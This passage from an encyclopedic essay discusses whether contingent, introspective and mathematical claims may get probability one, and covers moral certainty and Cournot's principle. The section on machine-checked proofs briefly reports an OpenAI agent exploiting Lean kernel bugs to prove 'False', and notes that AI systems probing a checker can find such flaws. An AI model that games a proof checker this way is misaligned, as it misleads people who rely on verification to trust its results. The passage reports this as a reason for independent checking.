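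Greco's account of reasoning in two stages leads to a similar view. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Probability 1*, Greco says that the first stage uses outright belief to exclude most possibilities before credences come in. Any probability function gives one to the whole set of possibilities it covers, so whatever is true in all the remaining possibilities gets credence one. Greco also applies this to lotteries, and thinks people don't flatly say "your ticket lost" before the draw, however bad the odds, because they haven't excluded the possibility that it won.

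### Staking everything for a penny

The standard objection to all of these views is a bet. If a claim has probability one, a bet that pays a penny if it is true and costs £10 million if it is false has an expected value of one penny:

1 × £0.01 − 0 × £10,000,000 = £0.01

Someone with credence one should accept the bet even if the stake is a person's life. In Greco's version, a computer screen shows that it is 9:55. Asked the time, Greco would say "9:55" without hesitation, but he would not bet his life on it for a penny, because the clock might be a little fast or might have missed the change to daylight saving time. As Easwaran noted about Williamson's torture case, a credence extremely close to one leads to the same bet. Any odds better than a billion to one would be enough to justify betting £10 million to win a penny. But only a person whose credence is below one has some stake at which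 they should refuse.

Clarke and Greco reply that the offer itself changes what the person believes. In Greco's story, Huey, Dewey and Louie are explaining a board game to Scrooge and tell him that the die will show a number from one to six. Scrooge offers each of them a nickel if it does, but if it balances on an edge, he gets the money in their piggy banks and half of everything they ever earn. Louie wants to accept. Huey says that the die might land on an edge, though he has never seen it happen, and Dewey agrees that they should refuse.

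At first, the three of them took six outcomes seriously and gave each a credence of, say, 1/6, for a total of one. Huey's remark added a seventh outcome, and the total for the other six fell below one. Greco adds that the story works even if Scrooge has plainly never seen a die before, so that nobody can treat the offer as a hint about dice. Many philosophers of language think conversations generally work this way. People talk against a background of shared assumptions, and a word like "might" can bring back a possibility that those assumptions had excluded. Greco sees no reason why private thought should work differently.

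The obvious worry is that Huey's credence changed although the evidence didn't. *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness* rejects Clarke's account, on which a person's credence can be 1 in one context and lower in another with the same evidence. Greco rejects the natural reply that Huey always had some tiny credence that the die would land on an edge and simply hadn't used it, because this would defeat the purpose of ignoring possibilities. If people have to ignore most possibilities in order to decide anything, they can hardly also keep up-to-date credences in all of them. Greco also points to a psychological theory on which people assign credences on the spot, once a possibility strikes them as relevant.

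This is a plausible description of how people think, and it explains how sensible people avoid the bet, but it doesn't show why taking the bet would be wrong. Louie never took the edge seriously and was ready to sign away half his income for a nickel. On the context-relative account, his credence that the die would show a number was one, so accepting the bet maximized expected value. To say that he made a mistake, Clarke and Greco need a further rule about which possibilities a person ought to take seriously when the stakes are high, and probability theory can't supply one.

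As Greco acknowledges, Levi explicitly rejected the idea that such practical matters should affect which possibilities people take seriously. It seems to follow that someone who fully believes the die will show a number should take the nickel, and that anyone who would refuse on reflection doesn't fully believe it. A person who applied this test strictly would find that they fully believe very little.

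Williamson can reply that evidential probability isn't a measure of willingness to bet, or even of confidence. Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, warns that the phrase "degree of belief" can mean more than one thing. The reply blocks the objection, but evidential probability then can't be the number that people multiply by the stakes in every decision, and Williamson would need another account of why the bet is foolish. John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley, who also hold that people should act only on what they know, argue instead that whether a person knows something depends partly on what is at stake for them, so a person who knows that it is 9:55 may stop knowing it when offered the bet.

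A defender of Cromwell's rule could grant all this about human beings and still say that an ideal reasoner would never give a contingent claim credence one. On this view, outright belief is a second-best method for people who can't keep track of everything. Greco doubts that the ideal is coherent. A reasoner who never rules out a possibility or adds a new one must begin with every possibility they will ever need. But scientists sometimes think of new theories, and any collection of theories may be extendable to a larger one. Greco doesn't claim to show that this is true, only that defenders of the ideal have to assume it is false.

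People can partly avoid this difficulty by reserving some credence for "none of the above", which keeps their credence in every claim they can state below one, as the rule requires. But they still won't know how to update, because nobody can say how probable an observation is if the truth is something they haven't thought of.

### "I exist", "I am in pain" and "I am here now"

Cromwell's rule is harder to defend for a few claims that don't depend on observing anything outside the person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats "All bachelors are unmarried" as objectively certain, because it can't logically be false. "I exist" could have been false, since the speaker's parents might never have met, but no one can discover that they don't exist. The argument from learning assumes that some evidence would give the person a high credence in whatever they had ruled out. No such evidence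 is possible for these claims, so credence one doesn't make the person disregard any evidence.

This is why "I exist" can pass Tang's test, which a claim fails if a person could have credence one in it and be wrong. "The thermometer read 20" fails because people can misread a thermometer and still be completely sure of the reading.

"I am here now" is contingent too, since the speaker could have stayed in bed. But it is true whenever someone thinks it, because "here" refers to wherever they are. Tang discusses a similar example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. If we use "Julius" to name whoever invented the zip, we can know without research that Julius invented the zip, although that person might have become a baker instead. Both claims pass Tang's test, but neither gives the thinker much information. A person who wakes up in the dark can have credence one in "I am here now" without knowing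 what room they are in. If they are in the kitchen, "I am in the kitchen now" describes the same fact but fails the test, so credences must depend on how a person thinks of a fact, not just on the fact itself.

It is less clear whether the rule allows credence one in "I am in pain". Someone who expects a burn and feels an ice cube may judge for a moment that they are in pain, then realize that they were only cold. If a person can have full credence in that judgment and be wrong, the rule forbids credence one. Tang's own example is "this is an experience of blackness", thought while having the experience. According to some philosophers, the experience is part of the thought, so nobody can have the thought without the experience. On that view, the rule allows credence one. Tang doesn't take a side, and the rule applies either way, allowing credence one if and only if introspection can't go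 wrong in such a case.

These claims may not provide the certain foundation that C. I. Lewis wanted. Even if "I am in pain" passes at noon, by one o'clock the person is relying on memory to believe that they were in pain at noon, and people can be completely sure of a false memory. Tang's rule therefore allows credence one at noon and forbids it an hour later, but conditionalization would keep the credence at one for the rest of the person's life. Even for the evidence that seems hardest to doubt, anyone who accepts Tang's rule needs another way to lower a credence from one, such as Levi's contraction or recalculation from a standing function.

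## Whether logical and mathematical truths deserve probability one

Lindley exempted logical truths from Cromwell's rule, as the probability axioms all but required. Under the axioms, any claim that covers every possibility, such as "the chair will hold or it won't", gets credence one. A mathematical truth such as "53 is prime" also holds in every possible situation, so on the usual reading of the axioms it gets credence one too. But people often can't tell which claims are mathematical truths.

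### What the axioms require of a person

If A logically implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, because B is true whenever A is. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this to the 87,653rd digit of π. Suppose the digit is a 7. Every statement logically implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. Anyone who obeys the axioms of probability must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as they are that 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

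The Dutch book argument supports the same conclusion. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit will probably give each of the ten digits a credence of 0.1, and so pay 10p for a bet that pays £1 if the digit is 3. If the digit is 7, that bet loses in every possible situation. To be safe, the person would have to calculate the digit before betting. *How to apply Rates of Incoherence to Uncertainty about Logic and Mathematics* (2019) quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's 1967 objection that this would be wasteful if the calculation cost more than the prize. The paper proposes measuring how incoherent a person is, roughly by comparing their sure loss with the amounts at stake, so that the incoherence of not knowing a remote digit becomes a matter of degree.

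The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, warns that nobody directly observes a credence below one in a mathematical truth. We see only behavior, such as someone saying "I don't know that digit of π" or accusing a cashier of giving the wrong change after miscounting it. A defender of omniscience could explain this behavior differently, for example by saying that the person doesn't know which truth a sentence expresses. But anyone who wants to use credences to predict which bets a person will accept needs a number near 0.1 for the digit, whatever they call it.

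Lindley wrote that, for most people, the probability that the millionth digit of π is 7 is 0.1, and that working it out changes what they know, much as an observation does. A scientist might give A a probability of 0.3, B 0.4, and "A or B" 0.6, which implies a probability of 0.1 that both are true. If the scientist then notices that A and B contradict each other, removing the 0.1 and rescaling the rest gives A a probability of 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, and B 0.3/0.9, or 0.33.

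Before noticing the contradiction, this scientist gave a probability of 0.1 to something logically impossible. So Lindley's exemption must mean that people may give impossible claims probability zero once they have done the logic, not that they must always do so. He wrote that "lengthy, accurate calculations" can settle the millionth digit, and that Cromwell's rule then doesn't apply. But the calculations have to be accurate, and someone who has just finished a very long one can't be completely sure that it contains no mistake.

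### Extending the rule to arithmetic

Arbital notes that some people argue Cromwell's rule should cover logical facts too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, made the best-known case in two essays from 2008.

*Infinite Certainty* argues that being 99.99% confident of a statement implies being able to make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once. It suggests that people might manage this with statements like "2 + 2 = 4", but not with ones like "53 is a prime number". To check 53, a person has to see that 2, 3, 5 and 7 don't divide it. This is easy to get right once, but over 10,000 new problems of similar difficulty, people will misread a number or lose concentration, and some numbers that look prime aren't, such as 51 (3 × 17) and 57 (3 × 19). Credence one would imply that a person could make such statements forever without error.

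The usual reply is that this describes the unreliability of people, not any uncertainty in arithmetic. No discovery could show that 53 has a factor, but a discovery could show that someone divided wrongly. The reply is correct about an ideal reasoner who never slips. A human being's credence in the result, however, has to take account of possible slips:

P(53 is prime) = P(no slip) + P(slip) × P(53 is prime, given a slip)

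If a person checks that 53 is prime, they might think they make a mistake in one of every 1,000 such checks, and that 53 would still have a 90% probability of being prime if they had made one. Their credence that 53 is prime should then be 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.9, or 0.9999. Distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty doesn't raise this number to one.

Tang's rule doesn't help here either. It allows credence one only if a person can tell without experience that nobody in their position could have that credence and be wrong. Nobody can be wrong in being certain that 53 is prime, because it couldn't have been false, so whether the rule allows certainty depends on whether the person can tell that it is true. But people can wrongly think they can tell, like a pupil who makes a mistake in division and concludes that 91 is prime.

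The frequency argument is weaker for the simplest truths. Someone who seemed to deny "if it rains, it rains" would probably have misunderstood the sentence. A person might misread some sentences in a list of 10,000 like it, but it is hard to say what it would be like to understand one and be wrong about it.

Yudkowsky's other argument, in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, uses log odds, which represent uncertainty as well as probabilities do. In log odds, credences of zero and one become minus and plus infinity, which aren't real numbers, so he proposes that 0 and 1 aren't probabilities. He acknowledges that this would mean rederiving theorems that assume the probabilities of all possibilities sum to one. But he points out that a real die's six faces don't cover everything, since it might land on its edge or get hit by a meteor.

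That is a good reason not to give the six faces a total probability of one, but the theory still needs a probability of one. The formula for odds already assumes that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to one. If "the die will show a six or it won't" had a probability of only 0.999999, the remaining millionth would have to belong to some further possibility, and there isn't one. A change of scale also can't show that a number is illegitimate. Zero becomes minus infinity on a logarithmic scale, but a bank balance can still be zero.

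The physicist E. T. Jaynes treated probability as an extension of logic. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) lists as one of his requirements that probabilities become 0 or 1 when information is complete, but it also calls assigning 0 or 1 an act of "faith". The two claims are compatible if information about the world is never complete.

Mathematics differs from empirical subjects because a false claim can't have a proof, at least if the axioms are true. Someone who could be sure they had a genuine proof would have an infinite likelihood ratio in the claim's favor. In practice, people have a page that looks like a proof, and such pages exist for false claims too, so the ratio they can use is finite.

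Dialetheists, who hold that some contradictions are true, would dispute even that a statement and its negation can't both be true. *Can a dialetheist stay regular?* (2024) argues that a dialetheist who accepts regularity seemingly must give true contradictions a positive credence, and that every way of fitting this into probability theory looks unattractive. Someone who thinks dialetheists have a small chance of being right has a milder form of the problem, because the standard axioms don't let them express that doubt.

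### Theories that leave room for mathematical doubt

If people should be unsure of some mathematical truths, they need a theory of how unsure to be. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed an early one in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). An ordinary Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money in every logically possible situation, but Hacking considered only the situations that are possible as far as the person knows. A pupil who hasn't tried dividing 91 by 7 can therefore have a credence of 0.5 in "91 is prime" without accepting bets that they could see were bound to lose. They need credence one only in what they know, and they can learn more by calculating.

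In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), the philosopher Daniel Garber objected that tying coherence to a person's knowledge brings a disputed concept into Bayesian theory and leaves little of the theory's mathematical structure. He developed his alternative to solve a problem raised by Clark Glymour. In 1915 Einstein showed that his theory of gravity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. This plainly counted in favor of Einstein's theory. But the astronomers already had a credence of one in the oddity, and conditionalizing on something with credence one changes nothing.

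Garber answered that what scientists learned in 1915 was that the theory entailed the oddity. A logically omniscient scientist would have known this as soon as they heard the theory. To allow for this discovery, Garber treated "the theory entails the oddity" as a single unanalyzed sentence, like "the chair will hold", so that the axioms don't force its probability to be 0 or 1. Suppose a physicist has a credence of 0.2 in the theory, and thinks it has a 50% probability of entailing the oddity if it is true and 10% if it is false. When the physicist works out that the theory entails the oddity, their credence in the theory rises to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.08), or about 0.56.

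Garber treats "A entails B" as a sentence with no internal structure, so he added a condition to tie it to entailment. Anyone who is certain of A, and certain that A entails B, must be certain of B. He proved that credences can meet this condition while nearly every sentence about entailment has a probability strictly between 0 and 1. His scientists still have to recognize every truth that follows from the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". A truth table for checking a statement built from 40 separate sentences has about a trillion rows. The theory also does not determine how probable an unproved entailment should be.

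Garrabrant and colleagues address that last question with a procedure called logical induction, which is based on an imaginary stock market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and its price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for it. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one by one. The prices must prevent any trader with an efficiently computable strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

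Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share a day. Once a proof appeared, every share would be worth $1, and the trader would gain 50 cents a day with no further risk. The trader would also profit if the price stayed at 90 or 99 cents, so prices must approach $1 for every provable statement and zero for every refutable one.

The prices can also become accurate before a proof is found. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers every input. A logical inductor, which is any reasoner whose prices meet the condition, eventually becomes confident of this for each new input before it could run the program. If no efficient method predicts remote digits of π, it settles on about 10% for each possible value of such a digit until it can calculate the answer.

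Garrabrant and colleagues extend Cromwell's rule to mathematics by asking reasoners not to assign probability 0 or 1 to statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A logical inductor can break this rule on a given day. If all its prices were set to zero on day 23, it would still satisfy the definition, which concerns only the long run. Zeros are permanent under ordinary conditionalization, but an inductor's zeros for these statements don't last, because traders would profit if they did.

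If the axioms can neither prove nor refute a statement, its price settles strictly between 0 and 1. It can't fall to zero because a trader could spend 50 cents on a share when the price drops below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it drops below 25, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 in total, but as the price approached zero, the potential value of the shares would grow without limit. Some true arithmetical statements can't be proved from the usual axioms, so on this account some mathematical truths never reach probability one, even in the limit.

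A simpler market could pay out only when someone proves a statement. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that such a market would price provability, not truth. Shares in a statement that the axioms neither prove nor disprove would be worth nothing, and so would shares in its negation. Logical induction avoids this by valuing shares in every situation that the proofs so far haven't ruled out, so the two prices can add up to one.

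Garrabrant and colleagues consider their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. Its guarantees apply only in the long run, so they don't determine what credence a mathematician should have today in an unproved conjecture. Still, it shows that a reasoner who follows a single rule against exploitation can move from doubt to near-certainty about provable statements without needing to be omniscient.

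### A test that leaves a known doubt

Doubt about a mathematical claim can sometimes be quantified. Encryption programs need prime numbers hundreds of digits long. Checking a candidate by dividing it by every smaller prime would take far too long, so many programs instead use a test developed by Gary Miller and Michael Rabin.

To test 91, the program picks a random number from 1 to 90, raises it to the 45th power, and finds the remainder after dividing by 91. If 91 were prime, the remainder would have to be 1 or 90, because the square of the 45th power is the 90th power, which would leave a remainder of 1 by Fermat's little theorem, and only 1 and 90 would have squares that leave 1. The number 2 leaves a remainder of 57, which proves that 91 isn't prime. But 10 leaves 90, so picking 10 would not have revealed this. Of the 90 possible choices, 18 leave a remainder of 1 or 90. For some numbers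 the test needs a few more squarings.

Rabin proved that an odd composite number passes a round of the Miller–Rabin primality test for at most a quarter of the possible bases. If the bases are chosen independently at random, it therefore passes k rounds with a probability of at most 4^−k. The probability that a number is composite given that it has passed also depends on how common primes are. Among odd numbers with about 300 digits, roughly 1 in 345 is prime, so before testing, the odds are about 344 to 1 against a randomly chosen one being prime.

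| Rounds passed | Highest chance that a composite passes | Resulting credence that the number is composite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 9.8 × 10^−4 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 9.5 × 10^−7 | 3.3 × 10^−4 |
| 20 | 9.1 × 10^−13 | 3.1 × 10^−10 |
| 40 | 8.3 × 10^−25 | 2.8 × 10^−22 |

The last column uses Rabin's worst case, but the test catches most large composites much more easily. Still, nobody should have a credence as extreme as the one in the bottom row. Suppose there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that a hardware fault or programming error makes the computer pass a composite number. Then the credence that the number is composite can't fall below about 3.4 × 10^−10, however many rounds the program runs. After about 20 rounds, running a different program on a different machine would help more than another 20 rounds.

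Written proofs have no built-in error rate, but people make mistakes in them. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. If a reader thinks that even one in 1,000 proofs of a certain kind contains a fatal error, and has no other evidence for the theorem, their credence in it should be about 0.999. Twenty rounds of the primality test can justify much more confidence than that. So a person can have better grounds for trusting the test, even though a correct proof rules out error and the test never does. The 4^−k figure also rests on a written proof, although many people have checked that one.

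### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Computers can also check proofs. In Lean, a widely used proof-checking language, people or AI systems write a statement and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), an audit of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about the distribution of prime numbers, keeps three matters apart:

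- whether the statement follows from the axioms in Lean's formal system
- whether the checking software works correctly
- whether the formal statement means what people intend it to mean

A successful check settles the first of these if the software works and nobody has bypassed it, for instance by adding an extra axiom.

According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug, found with the help of an OpenAI model, that could have let it accept false statements. A later version fixed three more such problems, one of which an OpenAI agent had used to prove "False" in two different ways. This is serious because, as *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains, a proof of "False" yields a proof of any statement.

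*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proving, adds that users must also trust the compiler that built the kernel and the operating system underneath it. It attacks the claim on Lean's website that the kernel guarantees "absolute correctness". That criticism is fair, but the existence of a bug doesn't mean that a particular proof exploits it. A person writing an honest proof is unlikely to hit a bug by accident, but an AI system that tries many ways of getting the kernel to accept something is more likely to find one, so a second, independently written checker is more useful for AI-written proofs. *ProofVMM* (2026) lists such a check among the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's criteria for a valid Lean proof, along with matching the theorem to a trusted version of its statement.

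Even with flawless software, a proof shows only that a statement follows from the axioms. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* explains that concluding the statement is true also requires Lean's underlying theory to be sound or, for some simple kinds of statement, just consistent. Another checker that uses the same theory can't remove doubt about the theory itself.

The kernel also can't detect that someone has formalized the wrong claim. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) relies on its human authors to confirm that the definitions match the geometry they intend. The project has 1,945,081 lines of Lean, and its authors consider a line-by-line reading unrealistic. Readers can leave the proof steps to the kernel and check the final statement and the definitions it uses. For "53 is prime" these are a few lines long, but a theorem in geometry can depend on long chains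 of definitions, and a mistake in any of them could change what the theorem means.

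## Practical certainty and how it is defined

People rely every day on claims that they could not honestly give probability one, such as that a chair will hold or that a long proof contains no mistake. Such a claim is practically certain if its probability is below one but close enough that a person can treat it as one for the purpose at hand.

A practically certain claim has finite log odds, so evidence can still overturn it. A theoretical probability of one is different because no evidence of positive probability can lower it. For example, the standard theory gives probability one to getting at least one tail in endless tosses of a fair coin.

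A person can therefore obey Cromwell's rule and still be practically certain of many things. The difficulty is deciding how close to one a probability must be to count as practical certainty.

### From moral certainty to a number

The older name for practical certainty is moral certainty. *The History of Moral Certainty as the Pre-History of Typicality* (Hubert, 2023) credits the term to Jean Gerson (1363–1429), a theologian in Paris. Some Christians of the time were so afraid of sinning by mistake that they could hardly act. Some worried, for example, that they had made a bad confession and should not take communion. Gerson answered that such decisions don't require complete certainty. He held that someone who has examined their conscience and taken good advice may go ahead and should dismiss any slight doubts. If both sides seem equally probable, they should wait until they have better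 grounds.

René Descartes applied the term more widely and set a higher standard. In *Principles of Philosophy* (1644) he defined moral certainty as "certainty which is sufficient to regulate our behavior", and contrasted it with absolute certainty, which a person has when they believe that something could not be otherwise. Someone who has never been to Rome can be morally certain that it exists. Descartes also imagined a letter in code. If a key turns the letter into sensible text, the reader can be morally certain that the key is right, although the writer might have used a different key to write something else. Descartes thought that people should follow the most probable opinion in daily life as if it were certain, but in his search for the foundations of knowledge he rejected everything he could doubt at all.

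Jakob Bernoulli gave numerical values for practical certainty, which he called moral certainty, in *Ars Conjectandi*, published in 1713, eight years after his death. *Translations from James Bernoulli* (Sung, 1966) includes an English version of the part on civil life. Bernoulli treated probability as a fraction of complete certainty and gave 999/1000 as an example of moral certainty. He warned against presenting the merely probable as absolutely certain, but he thought that in practice people have to treat what is morally certain as absolutely certain. He therefore wanted magistrates to fix the limit, perhaps at 99/100 or 999/1000, so that a judge would have a constant guideline and could not be biased. If courts convicted 10,000 people on evidence that just met the limit, about 100 of them would be innocent at 99/100 and about 10 at 999/1000.

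Bernoulli also needed moral certainty for his most famous theorem. Suppose an urn holds 3,000 white and 2,000 black pebbles, and someone repeatedly draws one and puts it back. With enough draws, the probability that the share of white pebbles drawn is close to 3/5 gets arbitrarily near to one but never reaches it. Anyone estimating unknown contents from the draws therefore has to treat a very high probability as certainty. Bernoulli calculated that 25,550 draws give odds of more than 1,000 to 1 that the share is within 1/50 of 3/5. His method was crude, and by a modern calculation about 6,500 draws are enough for the same odds.

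The naturalist Buffon tried to derive a limit for practical certainty from how people behave, in a 1777 essay translated in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010). He reasoned that people fear death more than anything else, so a risk of death that worries nobody must be negligible. His mortality tables gave odds of 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 would survive the next day. Men of that age don't fear dying within 24 hours, so Buffon concluded that any probability of 1 in 10,000 or less should count as zero.

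The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, Jakob's nephew, replied in a letter that people without this fear are not already ill, and that 1 in 100,000 would be a better figure. The historian Edward Gibbon, in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings*, accepted that people ignore the daily risk of death but put it down to thoughtlessness. He asked whether anyone would feel easy holding one of 10,000 tickets in a public lottery that was about to choose a person to die at once. Buffon's figure also depends on his choice of a day as the unit. A risk of 1 in 10,190 a day comes to about 3.5% a year, which few people would call negligible.

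Another of Buffon's figures is wrong. He held that an unexplained natural event that has happened 14 times in a row is morally certain to happen again, because he doubled the odds with each repetition and 2^14 is 16,384. But 1/16,384 is the probability that a fair coin lands heads 14 times in a row, not the probability that a regular event will fail the next time. With the uniform density that Lindley's scientist could use for a sequence of digits, 14 occurrences without a failure give odds of only 15 to 1 that the event will happen again. Buffon put the odds of tomorrow's sunrise, after 6,000 years of sunrises, at 2^2,189,999 to 1, which the same correction reduces to about 2.2 million to 1.

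According to *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables*, an old treatise on life annuities, the Marquis de Condorcet used a different method to estimate the probability below which a risk can be disregarded, and got a very different result. The treatise dismisses any such fraction as arbitrary, but accepts that people might find it useful to work out which risks their own temperament lets them disregard.

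### Cournot's principle

Augustin Cournot, a French mathematician and economist, gave small probabilities a larger role in 1843. He argued that a heavy cone could mathematically stand balanced on its tip, but that this is physically impossible because its probability is vanishingly small. In *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, Shafer and Vovk (2006) think Cournot was the first to say that probability theory gains empirical meaning only by declaring events with vanishingly small probability impossible. The mathematics only derives probabilities from other probabilities, so to predict what people will observe, someone has to say at some point that an event won't happen.

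Maurice Fréchet named this idea Cournot's principle in 1949. *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency* (Shafer, 2006) states it as the principle that an event of small or zero probability will not happen if it is singled out in advance. For example, if a fair coin is tossed 10,000 times, the probability of fewer than 4,700 or more than 5,300 heads is about 2 × 10^−9. The principle therefore predicts between 4,700 and 5,300 heads. If the coin lands heads 5,600 times, we should conclude that the coin or the tossing isn't fair.

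In 1939 Émile Borel, who called the principle "the only law of chance", proposed cutoffs for negligible probabilities of 10^−6 on the human scale, 10^−15 on the terrestrial scale and 10^−50 on the cosmic scale. According to the TalkOrigins Archive, a website about the dispute over evolution, the human figure came from the rate of traffic deaths in Paris before the Second World War, about one in a million. Borel multiplied this by 10^−9, for the population of the world, to get the terrestrial figure. The world then had a little over two billion people, so even this factor was rough. Borel chose the cutoffs by judgment, and no theorem supports them.

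Andrei Kolmogorov included practical certainty in the 1933 book that set out the standard axioms. Shafer and Vovk translate his two principles, which apply to conditions that can recur any number of times:

- If the conditions recur many times, one can be practically certain that the frequency of an event will differ only slightly from its probability.
- If an event's probability is very small, one can be practically certain that it will not occur on a single occasion.

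Kolmogorov added that probability zero does not mean impossibility. An event of probability zero is practically impossible on any one occasion but might still turn up in a long series. His principles therefore don't conflict with Cromwell's rule. Borel went further in 1930, writing that science must treat probabilities below about 10^−1000 as exactly zero. Rounding a credence in a contingent claim down to zero in this way would break the rule.

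Many German writers rejected the principle. Emanuel Czuber, who wrote an influential textbook, objected that an event can still happen however small its probability. The philosopher Johannes von Kries would say only that a large gap between frequency and probability is as unlikely as a long run of successes. Shafer and Vovk regard the dispute as partly a quibble about words, because both sides would act as if a very improbable event weren't going to happen.

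Under a milder version of the principle, improbable events happen only rarely in repeated trials. Czuber could hardly object to that, but it implies nothing about the next 10,000 tosses in particular. Someone who estimates a probability from an observed frequency assumes that what usually happens has happened this time, and the milder version does not justify that assumption.

### Some ticket must win

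The best-known objection to Cournot's principle is that improbable events happen all the time. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, the principle implies that each ticket will lose, yet one must win. This lottery paradox also arises for the view that belief is credence above a threshold. Shafer (2024) reports in *Modernizing Cournot's Principle* that Persi Diaconis and Brian Skyrms call the principle "a remarkably persistent fallacy".

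The requirement to name the event in advance answers part of the objection. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of 52 cards has a probability of about 10^−68, far below Borel's cosmic limit, yet every shuffle produces one such order. But if someone had written down one order beforehand, and eight billion people had each shuffled a pack every second since the Big Bang, the probability that any of them had produced that order would be about 4 × 10^−41.

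Naming an event in advance matters because the named event is usually one that some other hypothesis makes likely. Suppose a lottery official's cousin holds one of the million tickets, and an observer gives probability 1 in 10,000 to the hypothesis that the official has rigged the draw for the cousin. If the cousin wins, the result is a million times more likely if the draw was rigged this way than if it was fair, so the odds of rigging rise from 1:9,999 to about 100:1. If a stranger wins, the observer has no such reason for suspicion. The calculation is the same even if the observer never thought about the cousin until after the draw. Writing the event down beforehand is still useful, because people can nearly always find some pattern in a result afterward and invent a hypothesis to fit it.

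This doesn't remove the paradox, because someone could name every ticket in advance. Kolmogorov addressed this in a remark on his principles. If two claims are both practically certain, it is practically certain that both are true, though slightly less so. The same doesn't follow for a very large number of claims. If each of n claims has a probability of at most e of being false, the probability that at least one is false is at most n × e. The table shows the probability that all the claims are true when each has probability 0.999999.

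| Number of claims | "This ticket will lose", for tickets in one lottery | Independent claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 100,000 | 0.9 | 0.905 |
| 500,000 | 0.5 | 0.607 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.368 |

People can be practically certain of each claim in a set without being practically certain that all of them are true. Someone with a lottery ticket can reasonably plan on losing, but the organizer cannot reasonably plan on every ticket losing.

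Shafer gives an example in which a government took that risk. In the old French state lottery, officials drew five numbers from 90, and a player could bet on all five. There are 43,949,268 possible combinations, and the government ignored the possibility that anyone would guess the right one. With one such bet this was safe. With a million independent bets, the probability that at least one would win was about 2%, and with 30 million it was about one half.

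Shafer also asks why almost nobody raised the paradox before about 1960. One suggestion is that earlier writers did not start with probabilities for every possible event. They worked out one probability at a time and made a prediction when it was high. Shafer proposes going back to something like this practice, predicting only a few events whose high probability has a simple proof. This fits how people use predictions, since nobody can make billions of them, but someone still has to decide which proofs count as simple.

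### Two recent reformulations

Galvan (2024), in *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability*, defines practical certainty by an experiment in which someone selects an event and then runs a long series of trials. The event is practically certain if and only if it happens in very nearly all of them. Selecting the event first prevents anyone from choosing one because it happened to occur.

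Galvan then uses this definition to say when a probability distribution P correctly describes, or governs, an experiment. Let Pⁿ be the joint distribution of n independent trials under P. P governs the experiment if there is a number δ below one such that, for every n, every event with a probability of at least δ under Pⁿ is practically certain in a run of n trials.

He proves that at most one set of probabilities can govern an experiment. Suppose one candidate gives heads a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.6. In 2,000 tosses, each candidate gives a probability above 0.9999 to a range for the share of heads: 0.45 to 0.55 for the first and 0.55 to 0.65 for the second. If both candidates governed the experiment, both results would be practically certain with enough tosses. But the results exclude each other, so they can't both happen nearly every time. The same argument works for any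 two different probabilities, however close together.

The proof needs only the assumption that no two practically certain events exclude each other. Galvan doesn't assume that any number of them can all happen together, so the lottery causes no contradiction. The definition is narrower than the ordinary idea because it applies only to repeatable experiments, so it doesn't cover whether a particular old chair will hold tonight. Galvan also allows that the test may occasionally give a wrong result, so a person who relies on one long series must already be practically certain that the series wasn't a fluke.

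In 2026, Shafer proposed testing forecasts with bets instead of small probabilities. The tester starts with one imaginary unit of money and bets against the forecaster at the odds the forecasts imply, without ever adding more money. The betting score is the factor by which the money has grown. For example, one unit staked on an event with a forecast probability of 1 in 1,000 becomes 1,000 units if the event happens. If the forecasts are right, the expected final amount is one unit, so the probability of finishing with 1,000 units or more is at most 1 in 1,000. A high score discredits the forecaster much as an improbable event would under Cournot's principle.

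A tester can also bet repeatedly. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 10% probability every day for ten days, and the tester stakes half of their current money on rain each day. A wet day multiplies the money by 5.5 and a dry day halves it. If it rains on five of the ten days, the score is 5.5^5 × 0.5^5, or about 157.

This method deals with the lottery. Testers must bet before the draw, so they score nothing from a winning ticket they didn't back. If they back every ticket, they have to split one unit a million ways, and the winning ticket pays back exactly one unit. Shafer presents his new version of Cournot's principle as an inference from past to future. If a forecaster has consistently withstood certain betting strategies, people may predict that the forecaster will withstand similar ones.

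Using betting scores still requires a threshold. Shafer says that how large a score has to be depends partly on the reputations of the people involved. The scores show when to stop trusting a forecaster, but not when a trusted forecast of 0.999 is high enough to act on.

### Thresholds for probabilities and thresholds for choices

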